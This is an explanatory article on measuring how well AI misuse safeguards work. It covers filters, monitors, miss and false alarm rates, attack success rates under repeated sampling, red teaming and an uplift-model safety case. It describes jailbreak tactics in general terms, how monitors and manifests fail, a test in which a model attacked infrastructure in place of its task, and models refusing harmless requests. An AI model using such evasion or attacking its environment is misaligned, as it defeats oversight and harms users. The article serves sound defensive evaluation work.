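# Measuring how well AI safeguards work in ordinary use

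## Safeguards, ordinary use and the three kinds of team

In AI safety, a safeguard is any measure that keeps an AI system from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents use several. The model itself declines some requests, filters screen its inputs and outputs, and the company monitors for misuse over longer periods and can suspend or ban accounts. Developers test these safeguards mostly by attacking them. A successful attack shows that a safeguard can fail, but not how often it fails in everyday use, how many legitimate users it turns away, or whether it is running at all in the product they use.

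### The layers, in the order of a request

When a user asks a chatbot for help breaking into a company's payroll system, access control has already determined what that user's account may do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists identity checks, tiers of access and staged release as forms of access control. Access control can also change how the model behaves. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about preparing the model GPT-6 Astra for release, describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that the company rates as higher risk.

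Next, the input filter scores the request before the model answers. It is usually a classifier, a program that sorts text into allowed and disallowed. A developer can instruct a second language model to judge each request, which is easy to set up but expensive at scale, or train a model specially for the task. A probe is cheaper and adds almost no delay. It is a very small classifier that works from the main model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text).

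If the request passes, the next safeguard is trained refusal, which applies when the model writes its answer. During training, developers show the model examples of declined requests and reward the responses they prefer, until it turns down requests like this one without help from an outside program. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that further training on a few dozen harmful examples can undo the refusals, and that a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around them) may work by rephrasing the request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps.

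An output filter scores the model's answer, and some output filters can stop the answer while the model is still producing it. Monitoring software searches conversation histories afterwards for patterns that no single exchange reveals, and passes suspicious conversations to human reviewers. The last safeguard is account action, in which the company ends the session, bans the user or, in severe cases, contacts law enforcement.

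The slower layers matter because a single reply often doesn't reveal the harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes users who combine steps that are each permissible into something harmful, working across sessions and accounts. For biological weapons, OpenAI is less worried about one answer getting past one layer, because it expects anyone trying to make a weapon to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, and it relies on refusals, blocks and bans to interrupt them often enough. The company acknowledges that this expectation is a hypothesis. If it is right, a count of missed requests overstates the harm done.

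Agents, which run code and operate other software, need safeguards that cover their own conduct as well as their users'. OpenAI runs classifiers over Astra's reasoning and actions to look for unauthorised behaviour. A flagged task in ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex may pause until the user reviews it, but a flagged task stops if the request came through the programming interface for outside developers.

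Multiplying the layers' scores together gives the right combined score only if the layers fail independently. If refusal stops 90% of harmful requests and a filter also stops 90%, one request in a hundred gets past both when their failures are independent, but ten in a hundred get through when they fail on the same requests. The evidence suggests that their failures overlap. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) compared requests that a model had refused with requests it had answered, and every monitor flagged the refused ones more often. For WildGuard, one of the monitors, the ratio was 1.4 to 1. This is a good reason to test the layers together as well as separately. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends doing both, because testing one control alone locates its weak points and testing the combination comes closer to how the deployed system behaves.

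### Ordinary operation

Ordinary operation means the use that a deployed system receives. Nearly all of it is harmless, but a few users want harmful help, and some of them know how to attack a safeguard. The definition includes these users because without them a safeguard would have no harmful requests to miss.

Laboratory attacks differ from ordinary use in who is asking, what they ask and often which system is tested. For one of its jailbreak tests of Astra, OpenAI assembled a fixed set of prompts from attacker models instructed to break earlier GPT models. Those earlier models scored worse than Astra, which OpenAI says is expected because the prompts were designed to defeat them. It adds that the scores do not represent performance on real traffic. The test also ran on the model without the classifiers that surround it in production. Another test tempted models with the chance to attack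 the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving their task, and the result was 56% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for Astra. OpenAI warns that these figures, too, describe test conditions without cyber safeguards, not normal production use.

Test material taken from real conversations can still be unrepresentative of ordinary use. OpenAI's "Production Benchmarks" come from production data, but the company built them around cases that its existing models were handling badly, so they don't measure how common such conversations are.

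### Four outcomes and their rates

A safeguard that decides whether to let a request through can be right in two ways and wrong in two. It can block a harmful request (a correct block) or let it through (a missed case). It can block a legitimate request (a false refusal) or let it through (a correct pass). *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that watch other models for misbehaviour, gives the two standard error rates:

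- Miss rate = missed cases / (missed cases + correct blocks)
- False alarm rate = false refusals / (false refusals + correct passes)

The miss rate covers only harmful requests and the false alarm rate only harmless ones, so neither changes merely because harmful requests become rarer. Precision, the share of all blocks that are correct, depends on both kinds of request, so it falls a great deal.

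Evaluators have to decide what counts as a block before they can compute any of these measures. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts a false refusal whenever a harmless prompt gets no answer, whether a filter blocked it or the model declined, because the user can't tell the difference and has no reason to care. In that study, the model refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts on its own. The decision is harder when the model was about to decline a harmful request anyway. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) found that monitors flag a large share of users in this situation. These flags are correct if the evaluation counts harmful requests, but if it counts harmful outcomes, they are false alarms that interrupt an exchange or call in a human reviewer when no harm was coming.

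A safeguard can block more harmful requests while also refusing more harmless ones, so judging a change requires both error rates. On severe-risk biology prompts, OpenAI gives Astra a safety score of 0.998, against 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On harmless biology prompts, Astra scores 0.978 for avoiding needless refusals, against 0.989 for Sol. If these scores are plain shares of prompts, Astra needlessly refuses 2.2% of harmless biology prompts, twice Sol's 1.1%. The gain in safety may well justify that increase.

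### A million requests a day

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day and 100 of them are harmful. The base rate, the share of requests that are harmful before any safeguard acts, is then 0.01%. A filter stops 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. (The numbers are invented for the arithmetic.)

| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | 90 correct blocks | 10 missed cases |
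| 999,900 harmless requests | about 5,000 false refusals | about 994,900 correct passes |

The filter blocks about 5,090 requests, and 90 of those blocks are correct, which is a precision of 1.8%. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because the filter decides 99.5% of all requests correctly, while a filter that blocked nothing would score 99.99%.

The general formula, with *b* for the base rate, *c* for the share of harmful requests caught and *f* for the false alarm rate, is

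precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When *b* is tiny, most blocks are false refusals unless *f* is also tiny. For half of its blocks to be correct, this filter would have to cut its false refusals from one in 200 harmless requests to about one in 11,000, while still catching 90 of the 100 harmful ones. Psychologists call neglecting this effect the base-rate fallacy.

The assumed base rate can therefore determine the verdict on a safeguard before anyone tests it. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict a model's misbehaviour before it happens, computes precision at a base rate of 8%. That figure is the share of user queries that are malicious, which the paper uses as the closest available proxy for how often models misbehave. At 8%, the invented filter above would have a precision of 94%. PreAct-Bench set targets of at least 70% precision and a miss rate of at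 most 25%, and none of its monitors achieved the balance between the two that it describes as necessary for deployment.

Measured detectors behave as the formula predicts. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it gives a randomly chosen attacked run a higher score than a randomly chosen unattacked one about 88% of the time. With a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, and attacks making up 2% of runs, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. When attacks made up 0.1% of runs, precision fell to 0.004, or one true alert in 250. The study also found that the mix of harmless cases mattered as much as the rarity of attacks, since several detectors were more likely to flag harmless runs that resembled attacks than plainly innocent ones.

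A false alarm rate depends on the traffic as well as the filter. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* shows this with two public collections of chatbot conversations. Thresholds that flagged exactly 1% of harmless opening messages in one collection flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% in the other. A developer who tunes a filter on last year's users, or on another company's, may get a different false alarm rate than expected.

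The invented filter can still be acceptable with a precision under 2%, depending on what happens when it blocks a request. If the user sees a refusal and rephrases the question, 5,000 small annoyances may be acceptable for the sake of stopping 90 dangerous requests. If a block closes the account, the same filter is intolerable. If it sends the conversation to a human reviewer, somebody must review 5,090 cases a day. Because harmless requests are such a large majority, *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) treats over-flagging as a serious defect, and OpenAI warns that Astra's extra checks will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

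If a red team (testers who play the attacker) gets harmful requests past the same filter in 40 of 50 attempts, the attack success rate is 80%. We can't work out the filter's 0.5% false alarm rate from that result, because all 50 requests were harmful. A filter that blocks one harmless request in five could have the same attack success rate as this one, which blocks one in 200.

The 90% can't be derived from the 80% either. If the 80% were the everyday miss rate, the filter would stop 20 of the day's 100 harmful requests, but it stops 90. The gap depends on what share of real misusers attack as well as the red team does. Call that share *s*, and let *m* be the miss rate on everyone else's harmful requests. The overall miss rate is then 0.8*s* + *m*(1 − *s*). It would be 10% if no misusers were skilled and *m* were 10%, but also if one misuser in eight were skilled and the filter caught all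 the others. If every misuser learned the red team's methods, the filter would miss 80%. The red team's 50 attempts can't be used to estimate *s*, because *s* depends on the users. What an attack success rate does measure needs a separate analysis.

### Red, blue and purple teams

The team colours come from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace them to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the US military's formal use of "red team" to as early as the 1960s. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency brought the practice to computer security, using teams that simulated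 attackers to test classified systems.

In modern usage, a red team plays the adversary, while a blue team runs the defences, detects misuse and responds to it. In purple teaming, attackers and defenders work together so that each attack improves detection and response. According to *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, a red team should demonstrate what works for the defenders in an operational environment, as well as carry out successful break-ins. In the same entry, the blue team typically defends over a significant period and in a representative operational context, with a neutral white team as referee. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which governs simulated attacks on banks and other financial firms, defines purple teaming as "a collaborative testing activity that involves both the testers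 and the blue team".

AI developers adopted the attacking role first. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early proposal to use red teams in the field, described the blue team as "optional". *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) observes that, for generative AI, red-teaming has increasingly come to mean provoking a model into undesired responses. This exercise can be done without defenders. The financial rules keep the blue team unaware of the test because the European Commission expects security staff who know about a test to be more alert than in normal working conditions, which would change the result. Measurements of AI safeguards in ordinary use could be distorted in the same way.

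## What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate of 80% means a judge counted four in five attacks from some set as successful. Developers and researchers usually want to use it to conclude more, such as that one model is safer than another or that a new filter has helped. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that published rates often can't support such conclusions. The authors, all Microsoft employees, draw on statistics and the social sciences, where researchers often have to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as how democratic a country is.

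### The quantity behind the figure

They begin with a clinical trial that randomly assigns patients to a new treatment or the standard one. After three years, 65% of patients on the new treatment and 40% of those on the standard one are alive. These percentages describe only the patients in the trial. To claim that the new treatment would keep more patients alive in general, the researchers have to infer from their own patients to a wider population. To claim that the new treatment is better, they also have to justify judging it by three-year survival, when side effects and cost might count against it. The two percentages are estimates of population quantities, which statisticians call estimands, and a claim that one treatment is superior is about the estimands.

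An attack success rate is also an estimate, in this case of the probability that an attack succeeds under a particular threat model, which Chouldechova and colleagues define by three components. Each component corresponds to a practical part of the test.

| Threat model | Counterpart in the test |
|---|---|
| Success criteria: which responses really are harmful | A judge, human or automated, that labels each response |
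| Distribution of goals: what attackers want, and how often | A list of harmful requests |
| Conditions: the attacker's resources, knowledge and constraints | The attack method, the number of tries and the model's settings |

Two testers who assume different threat models are measuring different quantities, even if they test the same system on the same day.

The paper sets two requirements for comparing rates. The first is conceptual coherence, which means the estimands must be worth comparing. Medical researchers wouldn't compare two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. The second is measurement validity, which means each rate must measure its own estimand accurately. Running more attacks reduces random error but can't correct a mismatch between estimands or a judge that errs in one direction.

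### One try or several hundred

Despite its name, an attack success rate usually gives the share of goals that the attackers achieved. A tester who tries each harmful request several times has to combine the results somehow, and a common rule is to count the request as a success if any try got through. If every try has the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

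1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

The red team in the previous section's invented example had a success rate of 80%. That figure could describe very different filters, depending on how many tries the testers allowed:

| Tries per request | Chance per try that gives a rate of 80% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 100 | 1.6% |
| 392 | 0.4% |

The last row comes from a published comparison. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their attack method succeeded on 89% of requests to a version of the open model Llama 2, against 31% for an older method. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the 89% was calculated from the best-scoring of 392 responses to each request, and the 31% from a single response. The figures therefore can't show which method is more effective.

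To find out how much the extra tries had contributed, they reran the experiment with 100 harmful requests, collecting 49 responses to each request at every setting. On the larger of the two Llama 2 chat models they tested, about 20% of single responses succeeded at nearly every setting. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Raising the temperature made success less likely for many requests, but for others it raised the chance from practically zero to slightly above zero. This barely changed the average, but more requests succeeded at least once because even a small chance per try adds up over 49 tries.

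An extreme case shows why the spread matters. Suppose every request in one test has a 1% chance of success per try, while in another test one request in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do. Both tests have a one-try rate of 1%. After 90 tries at each request, the rate is about 60% in the first test and still 1% in the second.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a forecasting method. They model how the chance of success varies across requests with a Beta distribution, a standard model for unknown probabilities. For large *N*, the share of requests that succeed within *N* tries is then roughly 1 − *C*/*N*^*a*, where *C* and *a* depend on that distribution. When many requests have almost no chance of success, *a* is small and the rate climbs slowly. Using 100 tries per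 request, their best estimator predicted the rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that attacks can change rank as tries increase. On GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. They caution that the fitted numbers apply to the chosen set of requests, so a different set may follow a different curve.

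Much of the success of some elaborate attacks may come from repetition. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attack methods, allowing about 50 tries per request, with a baseline of sending the plain request once. For one Llama 2 model, the baseline success rate was 31% and the best attack reached 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests 50 times at a very high temperature, the success rate was 83%. They used a different judge, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, but most of the other attacks on that model scored below 60% in the earlier comparison.

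The effect also appears at an ordinary temperature. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 plain harmful requests to a Llama 2 model at the default temperature of a popular program for running open models. None succeeded on a single try. With 100 tries each, half of the requests succeeded at least once, according to an automated judge that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. One author read the responses and put the share at about 42%, using a method the paper calls informal. The model is small and old by 2026 standards, so the percentages don't carry over to current products, but more tries still give a request more chances to succeed at least once.

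In ordinary use, *K* depends on the users and on the company's other safeguards. The one-try rate applies to someone who asks once and gives up. If each try has a 1% chance of success and the company bans an account after five tries, the account has about a 5% chance of succeeding, compared with 60% for 90 tries. A test that allows unlimited tries ignores the ban, while a single-try test doesn't cover users who keep trying and may also open a second account.

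Attackers can vary their method as well as repeat it. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran 36 versions of one attack against an open model, using 100 harmful requests. The average version succeeded on 16% of the requests and the best on 81%, while each request succeeded with at least one version. Maple and colleagues want researchers to publish all three figures, because reporting only the best version overstates typical performance and understates how many requests are vulnerable. The 16% average doesn't predict the success rate among real users, since it gives each version equal weight and users may favour a few.

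### Errors in the judge and the requests

The judge's mistakes also feed into the rate. Let α be the true probability of success, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The reported rate will on average be

*t*α + *f*(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally vulnerable, with α at 50%, and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. The reported rates still average 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because *t* is 90% and *f* is 30% for the first system, but 76% and 16% for the second. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed a similar problem in practice. Their judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but seldom made that mistake with other models.

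False successes distort the measured rate more when real successes are rare, as they probably are in ordinary use. For example, a judge might have a *t* of 90% and an *f* of 5%. If 80% of attacks truly succeed, the measured rate is 73%, which is tolerable. If 1% of harmful requests truly succeed, the measured rate is 5.9%, almost six times the true rate. A judge that is good enough for a red-team exercise may therefore be useless for estimating failures in ordinary use.

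Some judges are much worse than this. Nguyen and colleagues tested one that looks only for stock phrases of refusal and treats any response without them as a success. With this judge, the success rate in the experiment with 100 tries per request was 100% instead of 50%, because every request had produced at least one response without a stock refusal, though some of those responses were incoherent. In the same study, attacks that translated requests into less common languages succeeded in 96% of cases according to the phrase check and in 2.7% according to the judge that scored the answers. Of 50 responses reviewed from one model, 31 merely translated the request back into English. The phrase check plainly counted failed attacks as successes, but 2.7% may not be the true figure, because nobody has independently validated the second judge in this setting either.

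Mistakes in the list of requests are easier to overlook. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests intended to violate AI companies' usage policies, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. They reported that attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded more than 80% of the time for requests about political activities, even though OpenAI prohibited such activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests against the policy and concluded that one clearly violated it, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

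When such a list includes a harmless request, the test scores the model's response incorrectly. If the model answers the question about dating apps, it helps a legitimate user, but the test counts the answer as a successful attack. If it refuses, its attack success rate falls, which counts as an improvement even though false refusals are the error that ordinary users are most likely to notice.

### From chosen attacks to ordinary requests

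Even if the judge is perfect and every request on the list is harmful, the attack success rate can be far from the everyday miss rate, because testers choose attacks that may succeed. Automated methods revise a prompt until it works, and human testers take shortcuts. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* describes an exercise in which testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because the model produced it easily. Their successes show where the model is weak, but real misusers may want something else.

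The mix of requests in a test can change the result a great deal. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a safeguard misses 60% of harmful requests of one kind and 2% of another. A test with equal numbers of each gives a miss rate of 31%. If the first kind makes up only 5% of the harmful requests that users send, the miss rate in ordinary use is 4.9%. A developer could reweight the test results if they knew the real shares and if the test requests within each kind were about as hard to stop as the real ones, but testers rarely know either the shares or the relative difficulty.

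*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared the wording of two widely used collections of harmful test requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with that of 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. By its measures of textual similarity, the two collections differed from each other about as much as they differed from the real queries. The paper concludes that neither collection represents ordinary traffic, but it makes no such claim about real attacks, which the test requests might resemble closely. Settling that question would require a large public collection of real attack traffic, and the authors know of none. Similar wording is also only a rough guide, since two requests can share most of their words when only one is harmful.

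An attack success rate could in principle describe ordinary use. Chouldechova and colleagues consider a test that takes its goals for two kinds of harm from users' actual interactions with a deployed system. A difference between the two rates would then reflect how often the system complies with each kind of harmful request in the real world. For the rate to equal the everyday miss rate, the testers would also have to match users' skill and persistence and test the complete product with its filters and account bans, which would make the exercise closer to sampling traffic than to attacking a system.

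Even this ideal test would include no legitimate requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score of zero. Models have long refused harmless requests. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* cites research in which models declined to explain how to buy a can of Coke.

### What red teaming is good for

Doubts about red-teaming are older than this statistical argument. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, published in 2024, examined six exercises, most of them run by AI companies, and surveyed 104 research papers. It found no agreement on what red-teaming includes, who should do it or what testers should report. Two-thirds of the papers concerned only harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, where success criteria are hardest to define. The paper argues that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every worry about a model comes close to "security theater", meaning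 measures that appear to provide protection but don't.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reached a similar view in its report (CSET, 2025) on a workshop it held in December 2024 with people from academia, government and industry. CSET wrote that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can't guarantee that none does, and that its results are a snapshot under specific conditions. It also warned that the public often misunderstands the term, taking a company's promise to "red-team this model for safety" as an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards, when the company has only committed to a test. Its proposals included running the same test on a version of the model without safeguards, and releasing models to small groups first so that red teams could learn how people use them.

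A defender can reply that much of this criticism misses the point of red-teaming. Red teams exist to find flaws, and a biased choice of attacks helps them do that. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this. Their argument excludes red-teaming that serves as an "existence proof", meaning that it produces examples of harmful behaviour and uncovers problems nobody had thought to look for. The 2024 critique also supports the defender. In all six exercises, testers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seem to have missed, and the critique calls such tests "necessary but perhaps insufficient".

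The reply is strongest for severe harms. If one successful answer could contribute to a weapon, the developer has to worry about the most capable misuser as well as the typical one, and that person will make many tries and keep the best result. A rate that counts the best of several hundred tries may therefore be closer to what the developer needs to estimate than the one-try rate. It is evidence of what a skilled attacker can do under the stated conditions, though a better attacker might do more. Such results can also help estimate how much effort misuse would take.

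One successful attack shows that a flaw exists, whatever the distribution of attacks, as long as the judge was right about that response. Developers can rerun the same attack after a repair. If it still works, the repair has failed, but if it doesn't, an attacker may still find a variation that does.

Comparisons between systems can also be valid, but only if the goals, conditions and number of tries match, and the testers have checked the judge's error rates separately on each system. In OpenAI's jailbreak test of GPT-6 Astra, the conditions didn't match because the prompts came from attacks on earlier models. Astra's better score may reflect better safeguards, but an attacker working directly on Astra could have found different weaknesses.

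Finding flaws also does little good unless somebody fixes them. All six exercises uncovered problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision against releasing the model. The companies proposed or made various repairs, but as of 2024 they had often published too little about these repairs for *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* to determine whether the risks had been adequately addressed.

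## The UK safety case that turns attack tests into a risk estimate

Despite the problems with attack success rates, developers still need attack tests for the most severe kinds of misuse, because they could watch real traffic for a long time without seeing a weak safeguard fail. Suppose that, on average, one person a year uses a chatbot to help cause a catastrophe. If these events are random and independent, any three-month period has a 78% chance of passing without one. The developer would need three years without a catastrophe to rule out that rate with 95% confidence, and it would probably have replaced the model by then.

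Determined misusers also adapt. If one prompt fails, they can try another, and anyone who finds a prompt that works may publish it for less skilled people to copy. Traffic from the month before a prompt is published is therefore a poor guide to the month after. Some misuse may never be visible in the traffic. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* observes that a safeguard has to allow or block an answer before anyone can see how it will be used, and that an attacker can imitate both a harmless request and a harmless history of use. If monitoring classifies such a request as legitimate, the company underestimates misuse by an unknown amount.

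A red team doesn't have to wait for a rare misuser, and it can change its methods as a misuser would. This is the best argument for attack testing, and it is strongest where a single flaw is enough to cause harm.

### One wrong rule is enough

An AI agent that handles company data, for example, may have access to hundreds of tools, some of which read confidential sources such as a customer database. For each tool, someone writes a manifest that states what the tool may read and where its output may go. Enforcement software blocks any action that the manifests don't allow. If one manifest wrongly lets customer records leave the company, an attacker can use that route however good the other manifests are.

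*Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (Karunanithi, 2026) applies the earlier formula for repeated tries to confidential sources, assuming that each source has the same independent chance of a wrong rule. With 20 sources and a 5% chance of error in each, the chance of at least one opening is 64%. A tester who attacked every source once would still, on average, report that the rules block 95% of attacks. To keep the chance of any opening down to 5%, the error rate per source would have to fall to about 0.26%.

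An extra source adds another chance of a mistake, but an extra layer of the kind described at the start can only help, because a harmful request has to get past both the model's refusal and the filter.

Karunanithi ran the calculation through two real enforcement programs, using synthetic catalogues of tools with an 8% error rate. The programs blocked about 92% of attacks at every catalogue size, but the share of catalogues with an opening for attack rose from 22% with 10 tools to 99% with 200. The paper acknowledges that this rise follows from the arithmetic, but the experiment did show that the enforcement software offered no extra protection against a wrong rule.

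The 64% depends heavily on the errors being independent, and real errors seem to cluster. When Karunanithi had fifteen language models write manifests, a model that was too permissive about one source tended to be too permissive about others. If the 20 sources came in groups of five, with one decision for each group, the chance of an opening would be 19%. If a single decision covered all 20, it would be 5%. The average share of attacks blocked would be 95% in every case. Clustering makes it more likely that a catalogue has no openings, but a catalogue that does have them tends to have more.

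The most persuasive result comes from 114 real tools, for which experts also wrote rules as a comparison. The fifteen models' own manifests blocked 89% of attacks on average, but nine of the fifteen catalogues had at least one opening. If the errors had been independent, nearly all of the catalogues would have had one. When the models also received the organisation's policy, six catalogues had an opening, including one that blocked 92 of 93 attacks.

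A test of ordinary tasks could easily miss the one bad rule, which is a good reason to attack every source deliberately. The attacks also have to cover every route by which data could leave. In one set of 200-tool catalogues, testing only web routes found openings in 30%, while testing email and files as well found them in 99%. An opening doesn't mean that data would be stolen, and Karunanithi notes that the study doesn't measure how often an agent would take the dangerous route, whether an attacker could find it, or whether some other control would stop the request.

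The same gap remains even if flaws are unavoidable. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) presents a theoretical result about infinitely many guardrail errors, but acknowledges that the result sets no minimum for the average error and doesn't determine how likely or harmful a successful attack is. The gap is wider when a red team finds nothing, because its members may just have run out of time. To judge the deployed system from a successful or failed attack, a developer needs an argument about who the misusers are, how hard they will try and what other obstacles they face.

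### Five principles and a worked example

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has made one of the most complete attempts at such an argument. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, published in February 2025, sets out a five-step plan for assessing safeguards. The developer first states what the safeguards must achieve, including which misusers and harm it has in mind, and then describes the safeguards. The third and fourth steps cover the evaluation, which should continue after release. In the fifth, the developer argues from the evidence that the safeguards are sufficient.

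In May 2025, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, applied the five steps to an imaginary developer. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The team came from the AI Security Institute, the research organisation Redwood Research, the training programme MATS and MIT. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a post about the paper, the institute explains that it wanted measurements a developer could set a threshold on and use to make a release decision.

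The imaginary developer has an assistant that would be dangerous without safeguards. The developer wants to show that the safeguards keep expected harm below a threshold *T*, which could be measured in deaths or financial damage per year. The safety case covers one route to harm and one kind of misuser, a "novice" with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer has to argue separately that no other route or kind of user adds risk above the threshold.

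Its safeguards include most of the layers described earlier, among them identity checks and account bans. The developer also pays for reports of jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might spend. Every 24 hours it retrains the assistant and the filters on newly discovered jailbreaks, which the paper calls vulnerability patching.

### Measuring effort

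To test these safeguards, experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask along the way. A red team then tries to get useful answers. Its members can rephrase a request, split it up, search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them. They can also start with the easiest requests, although a real misuser would need the answers in a particular order. A grader scores each submission from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the answer from the assistant without safeguards).

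The team consists of contractors, who get a wage plus a bonus for success, and members of the public, who get paid only when they succeed. The developer drops contractors who do much worse than the rest, and none of them may own shares in the company, because someone with a financial interest in the release might not try very hard to prevent it.

Each member's results form a curve relating the time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled. This avoids one of the main problems with attack success rates. Testers don't have to decide whether 1 or 392 tries per request is fair, because every try takes time and the curve includes that time. The quality of the grader still matters. Nguyen and colleagues point out that such scores measure whether a response meets a criterion, not whether it would really help someone do harm.

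Bans need separate treatment. If the developer kept closing the red team's accounts, its members would spend much of their time opening new ones, and the results would become more erratic. So the developer leaves the accounts open, tells testers when they would have lost one, and adds a time penalty. A second red team determines the size of the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that the team can't use. For example, if someone fulfils a request after ten hours and two notional bans, and replacing an account takes three days, the recorded effort is six days and ten hours. (These numbers are invented.)

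The test also has to account for patching. A novice with a working jailbreak might use a few answers a day and spend the rest of the time on other work, so the developer may fix the flaw before the novice gets far. A tester has no other work to do and could get through the whole list of requests in an afternoon. The paper therefore has the developer patch during the test after every three fulfilled requests, or after 24 hours if that comes sooner. It chose three because its hypothetical experts think a novice could use at most three answers a day.

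If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer gets few chances to see whether patching works, so the paper suggests making several variations of each successful jailbreak and giving them to different testers. Finally, the developer combines all the curves and extends them beyond the time the testers had.

### From effort to expected harm

The developer still has to find out whether the extra effort would discourage anyone. Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model, where "uplift" means the harm that the assistant adds to what would have happened without it. The expected harm per year is

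*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time people spend on an attempt, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. The developer calculates *R* once with the safeguarded assistant and once with no assistant, and the difference is the uplift.

The red team's result enters through *p*. Suppose a novice with an assistant that never refused would make *Q* requests a day, so that *r* requests would take *r*/*Q* days. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes an additional time *E*(*r*), the novice has the same chance of success as before but reaches it later:

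*p*<sub>safeguarded</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>unsafeguarded</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

In an invented example, novices make ten attempts a year. An attempt has no chance of success until the novice has the answers to 60 requests, and a 5% chance after that. A novice who makes three requests a day gets those answers in 20 days from an assistant without safeguards. The red team finds that the safeguards add 40 days. Someone with no assistant would need 100 days to get equally far.

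| | Days needed | Attempts that last that long | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 100 | 2% | 0.01 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 60% | 0.30 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 60 | 6% | 0.03 |

The safeguards reduce the uplift from 0.29 successes a year to 0.02, because most people give up before the sixtieth day. The developer multiplies the remaining 0.02 by the damage per success and compares the result with *T*.

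Now suppose people are more patient, so that 18% of attempts last 60 days, up from 6%. Successes with the safeguarded assistant rise to 0.09 a year, and the uplift rises to 0.08, four times the earlier estimate, although the red team's result hasn't changed. If the number of attempts also doubles, so does the uplift. Measuring the red team's effort precisely doesn't correct a bad guess about how many attempts people will make or how long they will persist.

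Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They acknowledge that some are false, but say a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. For instance, they assume that every attempt is independent, that attempts are spread evenly over time, and that the assistant affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. They also want red-team members to be more skilled on average than novices, which makes the estimate more cautious.

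It is less obvious how to be conservative about the assumption that attempts are evenly spread, since a widely shared jailbreak could bring many attempts at once, just when the safeguards are weakest. The paper also warns against too much caution, because an evaluation that keeps raising false alarms would burden companies needlessly. It describes the uplift model as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but still more helpful than having none.

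### After release

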